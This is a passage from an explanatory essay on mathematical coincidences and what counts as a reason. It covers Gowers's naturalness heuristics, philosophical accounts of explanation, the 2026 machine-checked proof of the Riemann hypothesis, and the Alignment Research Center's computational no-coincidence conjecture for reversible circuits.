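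The philosopher Rosemarie Rheinwald argued in 1993 that whether a statement is natural or artificial depends partly on what one already believes. Gowers retells her example about hares. Field hares are always brown, while some Alpine hares are always white and others are brown in summer and white in winter. Rheinwald coined the word "su-wi-brote" for a colouring that covers all these cases, so that all hares are su-wi-brote. The word looks as contrived as "grue" to someone who has seen only brown hares, but someone who knows about Alpine hares can reasonably take well-chosen sightings as evidence that all hares are su-wi-brote. The quartic for the number of regions in a circle also looks contrived until one knows how fast that number can grow.

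### Arbitrary constants

Gowers suggests that a statement is more natural the less it relies on arbitrary constants. He illustrates this with the typesetting software LaTeX, which has one command to italicise a word and another to emphasise it. The results usually look the same, but in a passage already in italics, the italics command leaves the word indistinguishable from its surroundings, while the emphasis command switches it to upright type. The italics command is "rigid" because it names a particular typeface, whereas the emphasis command selects whichever typeface stands out.

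His main illustration comes from Copycat, a program that Douglas Hofstadter, Melanie Mitchell and others developed in 1988 to solve letter puzzles. Suppose abc changes to abd. What should abbcccdddd change to? Someone could answer "abd", on the rule that every string changes to abd, but this is plainly silly. Here are some better answers, starting with the most rigid:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
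| Replace the third letter with d | abdcccdddd |
| Replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet | abbcccddde |
| Replace every letter in the last group with the next letter | abbccceeee |
| Replace the last group with the one that would come next | abbccceeeee |

The first rule depends on the number 3 and the letter d. The last rule uses the string's pattern of one a, two b's, three c's and four d's, so the next group would be five e's. Most people find this answer by far the most satisfying.

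Two statements about groups illustrate the same idea in mathematics. Let e be the element of a group that does nothing, and let xⁿ mean x applied n times. A group is Abelian if the order in which we combine its elements never matters. Any group in which x² = e for every element x is Abelian, but a group in which x⁵ = e for every x may not be.

Gowers says that the first statement is also the more natural of the two, because its constant can be removed. The equation x² = e means that x undoes itself, which leads directly to a proof. Undoing "a then b" means undoing b and then undoing a, so if every element undoes itself, "a then b" equals "b then a". The 5 in the second statement has no such meaning. If that statement were true, Gowers would expect it to be a special case of something more general, such as the same statement for every prime.

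He is right, since 5 behaves like every other odd prime p. For each of them there is a non-Abelian group with p³ elements in which the pth power of every element is the identity e. For 5, the smallest such group has 125 elements, so anyone who tested only smaller groups would find that every group satisfying the condition is Abelian. This is weak evidence that the condition makes a group Abelian, because only three groups with fewer than 125 elements satisfy it.

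Some constants that look arbitrary have an explanation. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that the zeros of the zeta function lie on the vertical line through 1/2, apart from "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Both the number 1/2 and the exclusion of some zeros seem arbitrary. But Riemann found a related function, ξ(s), that has the same zeros without the trivial ones and satisfies ξ(s) = ξ(1 − s). The line through 1/2 is the only vertical line that this symmetry maps to itself.

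By contrast, Gowers designed an artificial formula for the Ramsey numbers R(k, k) of the previous section,

(2 + cos(π log₂ k)/10)^k,

whose k-th root swings forever between 1.9 and 2.1. If this agreed with R(k, k) up to some enormous k, he would not expect it to continue, because neither the 10 nor the cosine has any apparent connection with coloured lines between points.

Category theory has an exact definition of "natural". It applies to constructions, and in simple cases it rules out those that depend on an arbitrary choice. For example, we can describe the points of the plane x + y + z = 0 with two coordinates, but there is no obvious choice of axes, so a construction that depends on the axes is not natural. The same instinct makes us suspicious of arbitrary constants. But the definition doesn't compare conjectures, so it gives no reason to prefer Goldbach's to its variant.

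### The nice-formula principle

To explain why 31 and 57 are such good evidence for the quartic, Gowers states another rule of thumb, the nice-formula principle. Under this principle, a sequence that arises naturally in mathematics either has a nice formula or has no exact formula, in which case a nice formula at least approximates it. The primes are of the second kind, and the nth prime is approximately n log n. Gowers uses "formula" broadly to include rules that build each term from earlier ones, such as the rule for the Fibonacci numbers.

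The principle rules out formulas that are exact but bizarre, so it supports guesses that go far beyond the data. For example, without a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Gowers treated the horizontal positions of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function as a sequence. He reasoned that a sequence equal to 1/2 for trillions of terms, and for at least 40 percent of all terms, but not always, would be unlikely to have a nice formula, so the sequence should be constant.

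Gowers says that he can think of exceptions, where counting problems lead to bizarre formulas, but that they seem to be rare. The Borwein integrals come close to being one, because the first seven equal π/2 and the eighth is π times a fraction whose numerator and denominator each have 30 digits. The number of different groups with n elements is also awkward. It depends on how n breaks down into primes, so there is one group with 1,021 elements but more than 49 billion with 1,024, and no simple smooth formula could come close to both numbers.

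The claim that exceptions are rare also depends on which sequences count as arising naturally. Mathematicians prefer to study problems with tidy answers, so nice formulas are probably more common among the sequences they know best than among natural sequences in general.

### Shortest programs

The standard formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million 9s have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them.

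Gowers thinks this measure is too permissive to capture the miracles of ordinary mathematics. A short program can compute a million digits of π, so by this measure those digits are about as simple as a million 9s, even though nobody can see a pattern in them. He grants that learning that a short program had produced a random-looking sequence would often be very surprising. But counting every short program as a description adds a huge number of opportunities for a match, so each match is less surprising.

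The measure has two other drawbacks. No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so people can generally find only upper bounds. The measure also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the complexity of any object by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This hardly matters for a million digits, but six digits of π contain only about 20 bits of information, and the translating program could easily be longer.

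Description length still distinguishes between constants, which a simple ban on them would not. Gowers notes that 2^1,000,000,000 is a less artificial exception than a number of the same size with no short name. By this measure the variant of Goldbach's conjecture is only slightly more complicated than the original. Its extra length alone would make it perhaps a million or a billion times less likely, while the random model makes it less likely by a factor with more than 10^(300 million) digits. Simplicity therefore directly accounts for little of the variant's improbability, and matters mainly because it favours the plain random model over one with a built-in exception. The Alignment Research Center's version of the principle, described in a later section, is meant to avoid judgments of taste by fixing in advance which property counts as striking.

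### Does naturalness depend on who is looking?

On this account, a statement can become natural as we learn more. The quartic became natural once we knew a limit on the number of regions, and 1/2 became natural once Riemann found the symmetry. Gowers accepts this, and says that a miracle stops being one when somebody explains it. One might object that a principle about miracles is then only about what surprises particular people.

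Most of this dependence is harmless. The near-integer e^(π√163) astonishes someone who has never heard of Heegner numbers, but Hermite expected it. According to the principle, any match that looks outrageous has a reason. It doesn't apply to other matches, so both people can accept it. The reason for the twelve 9s after the decimal point existed whether or not either of them knew it.

The reverse argument, that a pattern probably doesn't exist because no reason for it is known, depends more heavily on knowledge, since mathematicians must judge which reasons exist from the ones they have met. A mathematician in 1970 could sensibly have said that the j-function almost certainly had nothing to do with finite simple groups, but an expert in 1980 would have given a very different estimate.

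The principle would be false if people could count *anything* as striking. If someone's telephone number is 626433, it matches the six digits of π that start at the 20th decimal. This is a one-in-a-million match with a very short description, "my number", but nobody thinks there is a reason for it. The principle has to exclude such descriptions, and the ban on arbitrary constants does so, since a telephone number has no connection with π. Everyone who uses the principle therefore has to share some standard of naturalness, even if they disagree about difficult cases.

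The disagreements matter less when the match is more improbable. If two people's ways of describing things differ by ten bits, their estimates of a coincidence's probability can differ by a factor of about a thousand. This is enough to change whether the six 9s in π count as surprising, since they had only 3.6 bits to spare. It could also make e^(π√163) look like luck, because that number has only about seven bits to spare in Press's notation. The similar near-integers for 43 and 67 would still need explaining. Thompson's first two sums for the Monster had a chance of about one in a trillion, and a factor of a thousand would still leave them at about one in a billion.

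## What counts as a reason

Every theorem has a proof, so the no-coincidence principle is nearly trivial if every proof counts as a reason. Computing 767 decimals of π proves that six 9s start at the 762nd, but the run remains just as surprising.

Gowers argues that a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would need a reason and that there probably isn't one. Simon DeDeo's *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* shows that this argument fails if a proof by exhaustive checking counts as a reason. Suppose the conjecture fails at some even number n with a thousand digits. Then there is a proof of the failure that goes through every prime p below n and shows that n − p is not prime. An undergraduate could write a program to generate this proof, although it would have more than 10^995 steps. Every counterexample would have a proof of this kind, and so would have a reason.

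DeDeo therefore proposes a weaker principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence has a reasonably efficient proof, meaning one whose length does not grow exponentially with the length of the statement. The counterexample takes about a thousand digits to write down but more than 10^995 steps to check from the list, so the list doesn't qualify as such a proof. An advantage of this principle is that nobody has to judge whether a proof is enlightening.

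But short proofs can be just as unenlightening. A computer can confirm the twelve 9s after the decimal point in e^(π√163) in a fraction of a second by calculating about thirty digits, but this doesn't reveal the connection to Heegner numbers. The calculation still satisfies the weak principle, so the principle predicts nothing about matches that can be checked quickly, which include most numerical coincidences.

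DeDeo doesn't claim that efficiency is enough to make a proof a good reason. He is more interested in truths that have no efficient proof. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, the number of such truths in elementary logic grows exponentially with their length. Others, most famously Gregory Chaitin, go further and hold that some truths have no reason. DeDeo finds it strange that mathematicians, who decide what to believe long before they have a proof, so often believe statements they can prove.

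### Sixteen numbers on a calculator

One example in the philosopher Marc Lange's *What Are Mathematical Coincidences (and Why Does It Matter)?* (2010) uses a calculator keypad, which has 7, 8, 9 in the top row, 4, 5, 6 in the middle and 1, 2, 3 at the bottom. Typing the three digits of any row, column or diagonal, then the same digits backwards, gives a six-digit number. The bottom row gives 123,321, the left column gives 147,741, and one of the diagonals gives 159,951. There are sixteen such numbers, because each of the eight lines can be typed in two directions, and all of them are multiples of 37.

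Sixteen divisions prove that all sixteen numbers are multiples of 37. For example, 123,321 is 37 × 3,333, 147,741 is 37 × 3,993, and 159,951 is 37 × 4,323. The probability that sixteen unrelated numbers would all be multiples of 37 is only about 1 in 10^25, and the divisions don't make the result less surprising.

One calculation covers all sixteen. Call the three digits a, b and c. They are always evenly spaced, because the keypad goes up in steps of 1 along a row, 3 along a column, and 2 or 4 along a diagonal. So a = b − d and c = b + d for some step d, which is negative when the digits go down. The number abccba is then

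100,001a + 10,010b + 1,100c = 111,111b − 98,901d.

Since 111,111 = 37 × 3,003 and 98,901 = 37 × 2,673, the number is a multiple of 37 whatever b and d are.

The choice of 37 also has a reason, which is that 37 divides 999. It follows that 1,000 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 37, so abccba leaves the same remainder as abc + cba. For evenly spaced digits that sum is 222b, and 222 is 6 × 37. The same method shows that digits that are not evenly spaced never work. Of the 1,000 numbers of the form abccba (allowing zeros at the front), exactly 50 are multiples of 37, whereas chance would give about 27. Sixteen of the 50 come from lines on the keypad. The others include 135,531, whose digits 1, 3 and 5 are evenly spaced but do not form a line on the keypad.

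Lange defines a mathematical coincidence as a combination of facts that has no common explanation. The facts may still have what he calls a common explainer. For instance, the twelfth decimals of π and e both follow from the laws of arithmetic, but by separate calculations. Whether a combination of facts is a coincidence in Lange's sense doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The sixteen calculator numbers were a coincidence in the everyday sense until somebody found the single proof, but they were never one in his sense.

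Any two proofs can be made into one by writing them one after the other, so Lange asks for an *explanatory* proof that covers all the facts. In *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014), he tries to say what makes a proof explanatory. On his account, when a theorem has a striking feature, such as a symmetry, a proof explains the theorem if it derives that feature from a similar one in its starting point.

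The equation x² − 2x + 5 = 0 has the solutions 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i, where i is the square root of −1. Whenever the coefficients of a polynomial equation are real numbers, any solutions that aren't real come in mirror-image pairs like this. A long algebraic calculation can prove this, but it makes the pairing look like luck. The explanatory proof starts from the fact that −i is also a square root of −1. Swapping i and −i leaves an equation with real coefficients unchanged, so the swap must turn every solution into a solution.

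On Lange's account, whether a proof explains a theorem depends on which of the theorem's features stand out, and a theorem with no striking feature leaves nothing to explain. This fits well with Gowers's principle, which applies only to matches that look outrageous. In Lange's terms, the principle says that no outrageous match is a coincidence, a substantial claim that could be false.

### Accidents, kinds and theories

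Lange's definition works best for a match between separate facts. Alan Baker's 2009 essay on mathematical accidents also covers general statements, which he regards as accidental if their only proofs split into unrelated cases. Such statements can be more or less accidental. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The 1976 proof by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken relied on a computer to check well over a thousand configurations, and a simplified proof of 1997 still needed 633. By Baker's standard, the theorem looks fairly accidental. Borcherds's check of a finite list, which left the genus-zero property of moonshine unexplained, has the same defect on a smaller scale.

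However, we can only examine the proofs we have. The 633 configurations show that the *known* proofs are disunited, but someone may yet find a better one. Lange's definition has the same problem. It makes coincidences objective, but in practice it is very hard to be sure that something is one, because it is hard to show that two facts have no common explanation.

David Corfield, in *Mathematical Kinds, or Being Kind to Mathematics* (2004), places mathematical facts on a scale from "happenstantial" to law-like. Near the happenstantial end are facts that depend on how we write numbers, such as 13 and 31 both being prime. Near the law-like end are facts about concepts that keep turning out to be useful, which mathematicians come to treat much as scientists treat natural kinds such as gold or water. McKay's equation, 196,884 = 196,883 + 1, moved a long way toward the law-like end between 1978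 and 1992 because mathematicians built the concepts that connect its numbers.

In *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* (2020), William D'Alessandro criticises "proof chauvinism", the assumption that explanation in mathematics always comes from explanatory proofs. His main example is Galois theory, which explains why some polynomial equations can be solved using only arithmetic and roots, while others, including many of degree five, cannot. The theory attaches to each equation a group of symmetries of its solutions, and the equation can be solved in this way exactly when the group breaks down into sufficiently simple pieces. D'Alessandro thinks the explanation comes from the theory and the way it redescribes the problem, not from any particular proof.

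If Gowers is right, a match could lack a common explanatory proof and still have a reason. For example, Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan have a good explanation, but not a proof, of why consecutive primes tend not to share a last digit. Lange's definition is therefore too strict for Gowers's purposes, because it would classify this bias as a coincidence if no proof were ever found.

Some philosophers doubt that there is any such thing as mathematical explanation for these accounts to describe. Mark Zelcer argued in *Against Mathematical Explanation* (2013) that the word "explanation" does not apply to mathematics in the way it applies to science. The calculator numbers are a fairly good reply. Whether or not we call the single calculation an explanation, it raises the chance that all sixteen numbers are multiples of 37 from one in 10^25 to certainty, and it lets us predict that 135,531 is also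 a multiple. Dividing each of the sixteen numbers by 37 gives no information about any other number.

### Seventeen million lines

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a natural test of what counts as a reason, because nobody could follow it. Before then, computers had found more than 12 trillion zeros of the zeta function, all on one line. Without a reason, this would be one of the most extreme coincidences known.

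Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The release of 20 November contained 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no paper to explain them. Alpöge said a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

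The proof is correct. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves that exact statement, and several independent checkers had accepted every step. Two of the checkers have themselves been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

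None of these tests requires anyone to know why the hypothesis is true. The Association for Human Mathematics wrote in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could reasonably claim "even to understand" the document. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

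A rival proof by Alessandro Masullo had the opposite problem. It is a 940-page draft, written without AI, which the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it within hours of Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than planned (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). About eight hours later Vakil added that several people, using different AI models, had reported problems in it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, wrote that mathematicians were still working through the draft on 24 November. A day later Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Masullo considered it far from ready. People can read Masullo's argument, but it explains the hypothesis only if someone can repair it.

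### Digesting the proof

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of the machine-checked proof that cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. According to Rubinstein, the shortest version proves exactly the same statements as the original, and six separate checking programs accepted it. Nearly all of the original lines were therefore unnecessary.

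People had also begun to describe the argument, which descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed around 1969 for the related problem of counting the solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b among the remainders after division by a prime p. The number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p, a limit that is the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's idea was to build a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, in the way that (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero M times at each solution, there can be at most D/M solutions.

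Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart of a repeated zero, so Alpöge and Claude used a long chain of theta lifts, each taking the place of one more repeat. A theta lift uses relatives of the theta function, which also appears in the partial explanation of e^π − π, to carry functions from one group of symmetries to another.

Rubinstein's working guide to the proof, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. The guide proves the two estimates with the help of published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but does not completely prove any of them.

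*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) takes a shorter route, starting from a sum over "inert" primes, which remain prime when we enlarge the whole numbers as in the theory of Heegner numbers. (In the system for √−163, for example, every prime below 41 is inert.) Holtz needs to bound the average of this sum in only one direction. This can be enough because a zero off the line would make such a sum swing too far both up and down, so ruling out the upward swings rules out the zero. But Holtz also doesn't derive the last arithmetic bound.

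Two weeks after the release, the only complete versions of the proof were in Lean, and both human accounts lacked a proof of the decisive bound. On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) described the path from the announcement to "rigorous human understanding" as likely to be arduous. The institute offers a million-dollar prize for the problem.

### Is the reason already there?

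The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof of this kind lacks what matters most. For most of history, they point out, people had to grasp the ideas that make a theorem true before they could prove it. Mathematicians could understand and share proofs, and anyone could in principle check one, which gave them a reason to believe the theorem without relying on testimony. A formal proof can pass every mechanical test without having any of these qualities. They think the flood of AI-generated proofs should lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

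Many mathematicians speak as though the reason exists and someone has to find it. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof", which presupposes that the proof has some. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists three results announced that day in order of how "digested" they were, with the Riemann proof last. In an earlier lecture, quoted by McBurnett, Tao said that in the final stage of digestion a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

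Much of this disagreement is about value. De Toffoli and Duede could accept that the Lean code contains ideas and still say that mathematicians gain little until someone understands them. The factual question is whether the code contains a reason that Lange or Gowers would recognise as one, or something closer to sixteen separate divisions.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't be just a list of separate cases, because the zeta function has infinitely many zeros and a finite proof can't deal with them one at a time. Any proof must therefore cover infinitely many zeros with the same argument, which is an important difference from the digits of π and e. The argument still might not be unified, since the proof of the four-colour theorem also covers infinitely many maps but goes through hundreds of configurations.

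The evidence so far suggests there is a reason. The proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, people can trace its main idea to a method that already worked in a simpler setting, and Holtz has reduced what remains to a single estimate. Such rapid progress would be surprising if the proof were mostly a collection of unrelated cases. But that estimate is the hard part, and the hard part of a proof can resist simplification for a long time. After fifty years, the four-colour theorem still has no proof that people can check by hand.

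A readable account could also explain something other than the verified proof. Torres summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch would matter less for the no-coincidence principle than for checking papers, because a correct explanation of the Riemann hypothesis would be a reason for it even if the explanation had nothing to do with Alpöge's code.

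### Three senses of "reason"

People in these debates use "reason" in at least three senses, and the same fact can have a reason in one sense but not in another:

| Fact | Any proof | An argument that unifies the cases or removes the surprise | An argument people understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| π and e share their twelfth decimal | Yes | None known | None known |
| The calculator numbers are multiples of 37 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
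| e^(π√163) is nearly whole | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consecutive primes tend not to share a last digit | Not in general | Yes | Yes |
| Coefficients for K3 surfaces match the group M24 | Yes | None known | None known |
| All the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on one line | Yes | Probably | Not yet |

The first sense is too weak for Gowers's principle. Under it, the principle is trivial for anything a computer can check, and the argument for Goldbach's conjecture fails because every counterexample would have a reason. The first sense is also too strong in one respect, since it excludes the heuristic arguments that number theorists rely on.

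The third sense is too demanding. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes the ideal form of such a reason as a "motivated explanation", which introduces each new idea only once the problem it addresses is clear, and which may start with a mistake that the reader can see how to correct. He concedes that no computer will ever check whether an explanation is motivated. If the no-coincidence principle guaranteed reasons of this kind, it would be partly a claim about the human mind, and it is not obvious why the zeros of the zeta function should have an explanation short enough for people to follow. The Riemann hypothesis would also count as an outrageous coincidence without a reason until somebody explained it.

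That leaves the second sense, an argument that makes the pattern expected. The argument must draw on something other than the pattern itself, because finding 12 trillion zeros on a line also leads us to expect the next one there, and nobody would call that an explanation. Unity and lack of surprise usually go together, since a single argument that covers every case leaves no case to chance. In this sense, the principle can be true of a pattern even if its reason is hidden in 76,000 lines of code or is never found.

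However, Gowers's evidence for the principle consists almost entirely of reasons in the third sense, because the reasons mathematicians remember finding for striking patterns are arguments that people understood. This matters most for his argument about π, which treats the failure to find a reason as evidence that there is none. But one reason takes 76,000 lines to write out, and people failed to find it for 167 years, so such a failure can be weak evidence.

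The Riemann hypothesis is only a partial parallel, because the reason for it was not a complete surprise. Mathematicians had known since the middle of the twentieth century that its counterpart for equations and remainders was true, and many of them expected a proof to follow similar lines. No comparable result suggests that the digits of π are biased. A mathematician who was extremely confident in 2023 that π is normal should be slightly less confident of that now, but should mainly be less confident about how much a failed search for reasons can prove.

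## A version of the principle for circuits

Gowers's principle is almost impossible to refute as it stands. The Alignment Research Center, which hopes to formalise the presumption of independence, wanted a version precise enough to be refuted. Its researchers formulated one in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in February 2025 in the center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. This version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, applies only to circuits rather than to mathematics in general.

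### Circuits, gates and advice

A circuit is a fixed series of simple operations on bits (0s and 1s). The bits travel along parallel wires, and each operation, or gate, takes the bits on a few wires and replaces them with new ones. A gate is reversible if its outputs determine its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, flips the bit on its third wire if the bits on the other two are both 1, and applying it twice restores the original bits. A reversible gate on three wires permutes the eight possible settings of three bits, so there are 8! = 40,320 such gates.

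A circuit made of reversible gates is also reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The circuit therefore computes a permutation, a reordering of the possible inputs. Gay, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* that gates on two wires can build only permutations that amount to systems of linear equations, which are easy to analyse however many gates there are.

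The conjecture also involves a verifier, a program that receives a circuit and a string of bits called the advice, and accepts or rejects. Advice can make a hard question easy. For instance, anyone given 5,347 as advice can factor Gowers's 35,873,023 with a single division. The verifier has to run in time polynomial in the circuit's size. Finding the advice may take far longer, because the conjecture is only about whether good advice exists.

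### The conjecture

In a reversible circuit with 3n wires, an input is a hit if its last n bits are all 0 and the last n bits of its output are also all 0. The circuit has property P if it has no hits.

When n is 1, there are three wires and four inputs that end in 0, and P holds if all four outputs end in 1. A circuit that flips only the last bit has P. In all, 576 of the 40,320 permutations of the eight possible inputs have P, or one in 70. For larger n, a circuit that flips every bit has P, because it turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones.

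The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier meets both of these conditions:

- For every reversible circuit with P, there is advice that makes the verifier accept, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes the verifier accept.

The difficulty is in meeting both conditions at once, since a verifier that accepted everything would meet the condition about P, and one that rejected everything would meet the condition about random circuits.

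Neyman suggests building a random circuit from n² layers. Each layer divides the 3n wires at random among n gates, and each gate is a random choice from the 40,320 possible gates. He doubts the details matter much, as long as the circuit is deep enough to mix its inputs well, but the choice of gates does matter. A circuit built only from Toffoli gates always sends an input of all zeros to itself, so it could never have P, and the conjecture would be trivially true.

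Each part of Gowers's principle has a counterpart:

| Informal principle | Conjecture |
|---|---|
| An apparently outrageous coincidence | A circuit that has P |
| The random model | Random reversible circuits, treated as random permutations |
| A reason | Advice that the verifier accepts |
| A mathematician's judgement that something is a reason | The verifier |
| Most things have no reason to be special | No advice works for 99 percent of random circuits |

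### How unlikely P is

An input that ends in n zeros has 2n free bits, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of their outputs ends in n zeros with probability 2^(−n), which gives 2^n hits on average. Treating the outputs as independent, the chance of no hits at all is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

The outputs of a permutation are not quite independent, because no two can be the same. The exact calculation gives about e^(−2^n − 1), so treating them as independent makes little difference. For n = 10 the chance is about 10^(−445), and for n = 20 it is about 10^(−455,000).

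As with the six 9s in π, a small chance probability means little until we count the opportunities, which here are all the circuits of the stated size. There are (3n)!/(6^n n!) ways to divide 3n wires into groups of three, and 40,320^n ways to choose the gates, so the number of circuits with n² layers is

[(3n)!/(6^n n!) × 40,320^n]^(n²).

Its natural logarithm is about n³ × (2 log n + 10). We should expect a circuit with P to exist by chance only if this logarithm exceeds 2^n.

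| n | Gates | Log of the number of circuits | 2^n | Circuits expected to have P by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 14,768 | 1,024 | about 10^(5,969) |
| 15 | 3,375 | 52,519 | 32,768 | about 10^(8,577) |
| 16 | 4,096 | 64,258 | 65,536 | about 10^(−556) |
| 20 | 8,000 | 129,020 | 1,048,576 | about 10^(−399,000) |

At n = 10 there should be a huge number of circuits that have P for no reason, though they make up a tiny fraction of the total. From n = 16 onwards there should be none, because 2^n grows much faster than n³ log n.

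The lucky cases at small n don't contradict the conjecture. For n up to 15 there are at most about a billion inputs to test, a fixed number, so the verifier can test them all without advice. At larger n, a circuit can also have P by luck if it has enough gates. For n = 20 this would take about 65,000 gates instead of 8,000, and in general the number needed grows almost as fast as 2^n. But the verifier is allowed more time for larger circuits, so it can again test every relevant input.

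### How well the random model fits

The table treats every circuit as a random permutation, but many circuits are nothing like one. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has P. It is one of e^129,020 circuits at n = 20, so a random draw produces it with a probability of at least e^(−129,020), far above the e^(−1,048,576) that the random-permutation model gives for P as a whole. The table therefore estimates only how many circuits have P by luck. Any other circuit with P must have it because of some structure, and the conjecture is that a verifier can always find a trace of that structure.

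Gowers introduced the random reversible circuit model in 1996, and he later conjectured that deep circuits of this kind are pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient test can tell them from random permutations. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026), in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, describe the conjecture as still wide open. This is not surprising, since a proof would also show that P and NP are different.

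Mathematicians have proved results about a few inputs at a time. A random circuit is k-wise independent if its outputs on any k different inputs are distributed as they would be for a random permutation. Gay and colleagues show that random circuits whose gates act only on neighbouring wires are very nearly k-wise independent once their depth is around k² times the number of wires, apart from logarithmic factors. In 2004 Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff conjectured that four-wise independence is enough for pseudorandomness in circuits built from simple local steps. Dujmovic and colleagues report that a 2025 paper refuted a standard form of this conjecture, and they refute the quantum version themselves. The counterexamples use specially designed distributions of gates, so they don't show that ordinary random circuits fail to be pseudorandom, but they do show that passing tests on a few inputs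 at a time is weak evidence of general randomness.

The conjecture requires something weaker, that P is rare among random circuits. If P were common, it would not be a coincidence, and Jacob Hilton, another researcher at the center, says the researchers there would then have to abandon the conjecture. For circuits like those of Gay and colleagues, two-wise independence is enough to prove that P is rare. If the outputs behave independently in pairs, the number of hits has mean 2^n and standard deviation about 2^(n/2). By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, the probability of no hits is then at most about 2^(−n), or one in a million at n = 20.

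There is also a lower limit on how often random circuits have P. A gate passes a given bit through to one of its outputs, either unchanged or flipped, with probability 3/35. A circuit has P if some bit that starts among the last n wires passes through every layer this way, is flipped an odd number of times, and ends among the last n. In a random circuit with n² layers, this happens with probability about (n/6) × (3/35)^(n²). For n = 10 that is about one in 10^106, far larger than the chance of having P by luck, which is one in 10^445.

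This fits Neyman's reply to a reader who asked why a random circuit with P should have a short explanation. The center had looked at randomly chosen small circuits with P, and the structure responsible for P was immediately evident. The calculation suggests why, since even at n = 10, where lucky cases exist, circuits with a surviving wire outnumber them by a factor of more than 10^300. The experiment is weak evidence for the conjecture, which covers *every* circuit with P, because a randomly chosen circuit nearly always has the most common and simplest kind of structure, and a counterexample would have to be among the rarest.

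### Versions that failed

The center reached this odd-looking property after simpler ones failed. It first considered ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the proposed coincidence was that the output is 1 for every input. Ordinary gates can lose information, so two different inputs can produce the same bits on every wire at some layer, and all later layers will then match too. In a deep random circuit, nearly all inputs eventually merge this way. Most such circuits therefore give the same output for every input, so it is no coincidence when one always outputs 1.

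Another flaw in this version was that the verifier did not need any advice. It could run the circuit on a hundred random inputs and accept if every output was 1. A circuit that behaved like a random function would pass with probability 2^(−100).

The next attempt used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. Sampling could no longer detect the coincidence, because even an ordinary circuit outputs all zeros on only about one in 2^n random inputs. But the merging problem remained, since a deep circuit will usually never output all zeros simply because it gives nearly every input the same output.

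Property P solves both problems. Fixing n of the 3n input wires at 0 leaves 2n free bits, and looking at n of the output wires gives n output bits, so P again holds exactly when a function from 2n bits to n bits never outputs all zeros. The difference is that reversible gates never map two different inputs to the same output. Neyman admits in his post that a clever sampling method might make this version trivial too, and says the center would then want to revise it.

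Before circuits, the center had tried the principle on triangles in graphs, where it turned out to be provable. Hilton describes three groups of n points, in which each pair of points from different groups is joined by a line with probability about 1/√n. The expected number of triangles is about n^1.5, give or take n^0.75. If the counts followed a bell curve, a count above n^(1.75+ε), for some fixed ε above 0, would be so unlikely that the expected number of such graphs among all 2^(3n²) possible graphs would be less than one. The verifier must run in time proportional to the number of lines, because with more time it could count the triangles.

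One working verifier takes as advice a list of positive and negative weights, of fixed total size, for the points in two of the groups. It multiplies the weights at the two ends of each line between these groups, adds up the products, and compares the total with what evenly spread lines would give. In a graph with that many triangles, either some choice of weights makes the total far too large or some points have far too many lines, and both are easy to check. A random graph almost never has either feature. So every outrageous graph has a short reason of a single kind, and Hilton took this to mean that the setting was not rich enough to be interesting.

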